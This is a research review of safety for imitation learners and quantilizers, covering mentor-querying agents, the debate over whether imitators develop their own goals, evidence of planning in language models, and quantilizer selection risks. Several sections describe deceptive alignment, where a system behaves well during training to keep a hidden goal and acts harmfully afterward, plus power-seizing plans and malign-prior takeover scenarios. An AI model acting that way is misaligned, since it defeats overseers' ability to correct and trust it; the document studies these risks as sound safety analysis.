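Practical systems usually replace the list of all possible models with something that takes less computation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review several such systems. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a second network to predict a driving imitator's errors, and called on the human when the predicted error passed a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) used an ensemble, a group of separately trained imitators, and deferred to the human when they disagreed too much. Hoque and colleagues (2021) added a second, lower threshold, so that a human who has taken over stays in control until the predicted error is clearly small again. This interrupts people less often but requires more answers in total. All of these experiments used settings that restart after a failure.

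An ensemble is a natural way to approximate the top set, but its members can share mistakes. If five networks learn from the same records and all assign the disastrous plan a probability of 10⁻⁵, the minimum is still 10⁻⁵. Even if each network independently had a 50% chance of overestimating any given action's probability, all five would overestimate it for one action in 32 on average, and a quantilizer could select from those actions. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction but are reluctant to recommend them where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important hypotheses.

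Conformal prediction, which roboticists use to decide when a robot should ask for help, works even if the model of the human is wrong. The designer records the probability the model gave to the human's actual choice in each of a set of past situations. In a new situation, the robot lists every option whose probability under the model is above roughly the lowest 5% of those recorded values, so that the list leaves out the human's choice at most 5% of the time. If the list has one option, the robot takes it, and if it has several, the robot asks.

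The guarantee holds if new situations come from the same mix as the recorded ones. It limits only the average error rate over that mix, so errors can concentrate in unusual situations. Limiting errors to one in a billion would take about a billion recorded situations. With fewer, the list has to include every option, so the robot always asks.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weighted list of models with a measure of similarity between situations. An agent makes T decisions, each with some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor always does the same thing in the same situation. The agent never learns how risky its actions were.

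They first prove that any agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 20,000. The safe action in one section can't be inferred from the others. An agent that makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

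The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. It also assumes that an action's risk differs between two situations by at most L times the distance between them, so an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every past situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. As T grows, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe and its query rate both approach zero.

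*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward in an environment that never resets, and improves the query rate. The table shows how the share of decisions on which the agent must ask for help depends on T and on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It ignores constant factors and logarithms, so only the trends are meaningful.

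| Source | n | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| Plaut and colleagues | 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | 10 | 72% | 61% |
| Plaut and colleagues | 10 | 53% | 39% |
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | any | 1% | 0.1% |

The last row looks best only because the table omits the constant s^(1/3), which is about 6 × 10¹⁶ for the travel agency. The rates in the other rows fall too slowly when the dimension n is high. With n = 10, the 2025 rate falls to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ decisions, and describing an office or a conversation could easily take more than ten numbers.

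The agent needs a reliable way to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know how to represent situations as numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimeters and one of 3.1 normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, a suitable measure would have to place the two far apart. Someone would have to know about such jumps in advance or build a detector for them, and the detector may classify an unfamiliar danger as familiar.

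The mentor in these theorems always does the same thing in the same situation, so the agent learns a single action rather than a distribution over actions. A quantilizer could use the distance rule to decide when to ask, but it would still need the probabilities of the other things people might do. The guarantees are also relative to the mentor, just as a quantilizer's is relative to its base distribution. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for an application that has no almost perfectly safe mentor.

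## The dispute over whether a human predictor could pursue goals of its own

Participants in the debate about treacherous models assumed that some models of a human might predict well for a while and then cause a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about whether training a network to imitate people would produce such a model. People make plans, so a network that predicts them well probably has to do some planning too. The worry is that this planning could come to serve a goal other than accurate prediction.

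Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took over the world and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Since training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such a catastrophe should justify every step of the scenario. They then answer six arguments from other writers.

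### Would an imitator learn to plan too well?

Krueger (2019) starts *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* from the premise that a good learning method should prefer simple explanations. An imitator of human decisions should therefore learn roughly the process behind them, including planning, but is unlikely to learn it exactly. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the imitator might learn to plan without those limits. Krueger later explained online that the concern is superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe than human planning.

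For example, suppose an office employee looks for savings until the electricity bill is 10% lower and then stops. A program that never stops cutting the bill is shorter, because it doesn't need the stopping rule.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee success, so the records are strong evidence against any model that plans that way. Suppose the relentless program is 100 bits shorter than an accurate model of the employee, which gives it 2¹⁰⁰ times the starting weight. Each time the employee does something that the accurate model gives a probability of 1/2 and the relentless program gives 1/1,000, that advantage shrinks by a factor of 500. Twelve such decisions eliminate it.

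The records can't rule out a model in which people plan normally in most situations but optimally in a few special ones. Cohen and Hutter call such a model "curiously cumbersome", which is a good reason to give it a low weight. But the theorem on reward-seeking policies shows that an ideal imitator never gives such models zero weight. A low weight protects someone who draws one sample from the imitator, but may not protect someone who searches for the highest-scoring output.

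Krueger also doubted that neural networks learn the way an ideal Bayesian reasoner does. A network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits and shortcuts, which would leave a dangerous period in between. But Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is. An imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless, and designers might be able to choose models that can't plan.

### Goals and abilities inside a predictor

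In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what information to acquire. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to an imitator. They suggest that part of the network, which they call a subagent, might direct its attention toward whatever improves its predictions. It might then realize that it could predict best by taking control of humanity and using all available resources for prediction.

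They answer that a subagent can pursue a goal only if it has beliefs about what its choices affect. Until now, its choices have affected only a computation that ends when the network makes its prediction. In the simplest model that fits this experience, its choices affect nothing outside that computation. To predict people, the subagent needs to understand the outside world, including the computer it runs on. But to compare its options, it also has to work out what would happen if it chose differently. A description of the world as it is doesn't supply this, so a model that connects each possible choice to a physical machine is more complicated.

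In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must contain the ability to work it out. Cohen and Hutter distinguish having this ability from acting on it. Suppose a planning routine receives a goal (manufacture computers), a list of possible actions (keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account) and a model of their effects. It returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something types those keystrokes. Inside an imitator, the list is only a step toward predicting what a person would do. The list also needs to be only as good as a person's plan, which is often decent but a bit lazy.

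A quantilizer over plans carries out the plan it selects. This is intended if the plan is one a person would make for the assigned task. The danger comes from plans that are much more powerful than a person's or that serve a different goal.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but assigning 20% probability to the next word before it is spoken would require an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. An actress who correctly guesses which mistakes a character would make isn't necessarily as prone to mistakes herself. Yudkowsky concludes that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, and that the resulting systems probably won't think as people do.

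Some readers objected that nearly every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, leaves room for superhuman performance, so this doesn't show how capable any actual predictor will become. Greater ability also doesn't by itself make an imitation less accurate. The chess model Maia-2 had information about the best move but still blundered like a weak player when set to imitate one. For a quantilizer, the extra ability matters only if it makes the imitator more likely to take actions that people wouldn't.

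Cohen and Hutter also discuss a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a text predictor comes to believe that it is in the origin story of a superintelligent AI and acts out the rest. They think a predictor would continue such a story only if its prompt had begun one. Even then, it would be predicting a human author, who could describe a takeover in a story but couldn't write a plan that would work.

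### Predicting well to gain influence

In 2016 Christiano described a stranger possibility for predictors that consider every computable hypothesis. Some of these hypotheses are short programs that simulate whole universes, and intelligent life might develop in some of those universes. The inhabitants might realize that someone elsewhere could be using such a predictor to make important decisions, and try to reproduce the data it receives. If they succeeded, the predictor would give more weight to the program that contains them because its predictions were correct. They would then change the program's output at a critical moment to serve their own interests.

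Such a program could compete with a true account of the data because the true account is also long. It has to specify the laws of physics and the exact source of the data, such as one particular camera on Earth. Christiano argued that an advanced civilization could send its data through places that are much easier to specify. In his made-up figures, one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of reading data from a universe picks out the camera, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ picks out the universe's highest-energy events, which a civilization might control.

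Cohen and Hutter reply that the inhabitants have to pick out the same camera themselves, from all the data sources they might want to reproduce. If the inhabitants choose at random from worlds that are important and exploitable, a simpler program could make the same random choice directly, without simulating a civilization. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the civilization were simpler, we should believe that something similar explains our own lives.

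*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a post by a former skeptic, concludes that Christiano's argument isn't obviously flawed. An ideal predictor of this kind has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Its data could come from inside a star, so it needs extra bits to specify that the source is a sensor on a machine built by intelligent beings. A hypothesis involving a civilization that cares only about influencing decision makers would need few extra bits to account for this detail.

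But that civilization would have to evolve fairly quickly in a simple universe, have enormous computing power, and care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis would also lose weight whenever an important moment passed without interference. The post's author guesses that such predictors are probably not dangerous in practice. Real networks are even less likely to have this problem, because they can't simulate whole universes.

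### Behaving well only during training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a danger they call deceptive alignment. A system might have a goal of its own, understand what training rewards, and perform well so that training doesn't change its goal. This danger doesn't require other universes.

In their example, a robot moves around a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A and can change its goal only after the first two runs. The robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the remaining three.

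Deceptive alignment therefore has three conditions:

- The system's goal extends beyond the next training update.
- The system knows that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The system expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

A system could learn about its situation from its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology stocks, reads about current AI for that purpose, and works out what kind of system it is. An imitator of human writing would also read a lot about AI training.

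Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation, although Hubinger has said the concern applies to any kind of training. They also doubt that a subagent in an imitator would form the necessary beliefs. It could know how AI training works without believing that it is a program that will survive the next update, and holding that belief wouldn't help it predict people.

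They also argue that a deceptive subagent couldn't protect itself from training. Some other part of the network has to calculate what a human would do, and during training the subagent only approves the result, which takes no intelligence. They expect training would tend to replace the subagent with something that always approves, and use the subagent's parameters to improve predictions, even if those parameters already help with prediction. Similarly, a network that can identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a song will gradually lose the second ability if training continues only on pictures.

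Hubinger and colleagues expected that training might instead leave the hidden goal unchanged. Once a system cooperates fully, its goal has almost no effect on its output, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. Both sides agree that the goal doesn't improve predictions, but they disagree about whether training removes it or preserves it. Cohen and Hutter say their argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture.

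### Unfamiliar power and further learning

One reader agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not with their main argument. The reader objected that people may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't, so history doesn't show what they would do if they could. The reader thought imitators were probably safe because they wouldn't become powerful enough, rather than because they had human motives.

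Another reader replied that most people have little use for ever more wealth, usually gain power gradually, and wouldn't want humanity to die out. The two disagreed about how many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. The first reader would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take it.

If even 1% of people would seize vast power when it was available, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranked this action first would take it every time. A perfect imitator would not prevent this, because the safety guarantee only limits expected harm relative to what people do.

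Another objection, raised by a participant in an online discussion, is that pure imitation would be too limited to be very useful, because people keep learning for weeks and months as they work on a problem. If designers add some other way for the system to keep learning after training, it is no longer a pure imitator. For example, a Pac-Man player that first learned from people who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it continued training to maximize its score.

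The other participant proposed imitating how people learn as well. The critic compared this to showing a network how the chess program AlphaZero improved from beginner to grandmaster, a rating of about 2500, and expecting the network to keep improving to 3500 by itself. The critic was confident this would fail. The proponent thought a future imitator could do it if it played about as many practice games as AlphaZero. If the proponent is right, an imitator could become superhuman without being trained on a score, but its later behavior would be an extrapolation with no human records to check it against.

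### Evidence of planning

Most of these arguments assume that predictors plan internally, and researchers have begun to test this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhymes. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its internal activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

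Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It also found a rhyme, but its representations of the final word affected the output only at the last moment, so it seems to have improvised. It sometimes planned on programming problems. For example, when sorting a list by its second column, it wrote a comma because it was going to specify that column later. The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, also planned, though less effectively. This finding is the most relevant to imitators because it shows that training on prediction alone can produce planning.

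Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a future word has to cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Reading the future word from the activations isn't enough, because researchers can also predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that model doesn't need to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between activations that reveal a coming rhyme and activations that change the rhyme when researchers replace them.

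One study tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest was reliably right when the answer was "an". Suppressing the representation of the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening it made "an" more likely.

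The largest model completed rhyming couplets with a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers could often switch it to a different rhyme by changing its activations at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the model had chosen those words to fit the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found differences between models of similar size. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break before the second line, when the model needs a rhyme, but not at the break after it. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at either point.

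All these models are much smaller or older than the best current ones, which probably plan more. But a model can plan a rhyme without having a separate goal, because the representation of "rabbit" helps produce a likely next line, which is what prediction training rewards. A separate goal would have to persist across different texts and sometimes lead the model to give up accuracy to achieve something else. None of these experiments found such a goal.

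Hanna and Ameisen also found that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for finding rhymes, rather than one general planner. They suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model acquires it only after simpler ways of reducing its training loss run out. This fits Cohen and Hutter's view that training keeps what improves prediction. Hanna and Ameisen add that ordinary text prediction may do little to encourage planning, because training supplies the correct word after each mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may encourage more planning.

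### What changes when a quantilizer selects the output

Cohen and Hutter's main argument is about what an imitator usually does, but a quantilizer can select plans that the imitator rarely writes. An imitator that writes a plan to seize power one time in 1,000, and otherwise writes plans exactly as people would, is excellent by any ordinary measure. Yet if the plans to seize power score highest and their total probability is at least q, a quantilizer chooses one every time, as in the example of tampering with the electricity meter.

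The table shows how hard this is to notice. The second column assumes that the imitator writes such plans with probability q.

| q | Chance that 100 ordinary samples contain no such plan | Highest probability that limits the quantilizer to one such plan in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 37% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 1 in 10 billion |

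These plans would have to rank near the top. If seizing power helps with most goals, as several of the arguments assume, it would also help to cut an electricity bill. Following Cohen and Hutter's point about human authors, even the best of 1,000 human-quality plans for taking over the world would probably fail, which offers some protection. An accurate ranking would therefore put such plans low, but a ranking based on the plans' claimed results could put them first, and a failed attempt could still do a lot of damage.

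Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance to agents that optimize against an imitator. In the study of the silent teacher, they and their colleagues warn that keeping an agent close to an imitator is an unreliable safeguard. The two positions are consistent because a hypothesis with a very low weight hardly affects an imitator's samples but can determine what an optimizer finds. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term. A quantilizer falls between the two groups, and a smaller q makes it more like the agents they consider dangerous.

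Selection would also make it easier for a subagent to get a harmful plan carried out. In a plain imitator, the subagent would have to raise the plan's probability to 50% to give it a 50% chance of being carried out. If people would never choose that plan, this would add 0.69 nats to the training loss each time the subagent did it during training. With a quantilizer that uses q = 0.001 and ranks the plan first, a probability of 0.05% would give the plan the same chance and add only 0.0005 nats, about 1,400 times less. However, the subagent would need to know roughly how the quantilizer ranks plans, and Cohen and Hutter's argument that training would replace the subagent with something more useful applies in both cases.

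A deceptively aligned imitator could cause harm even if the quantilizer did not make harmful plans more likely. It would imitate people perfectly during training, but once it recognized that training was over, it could give a harmful plan a probability of 100%. Raising q to 1 would then offer no protection, because every sample would be harmful.
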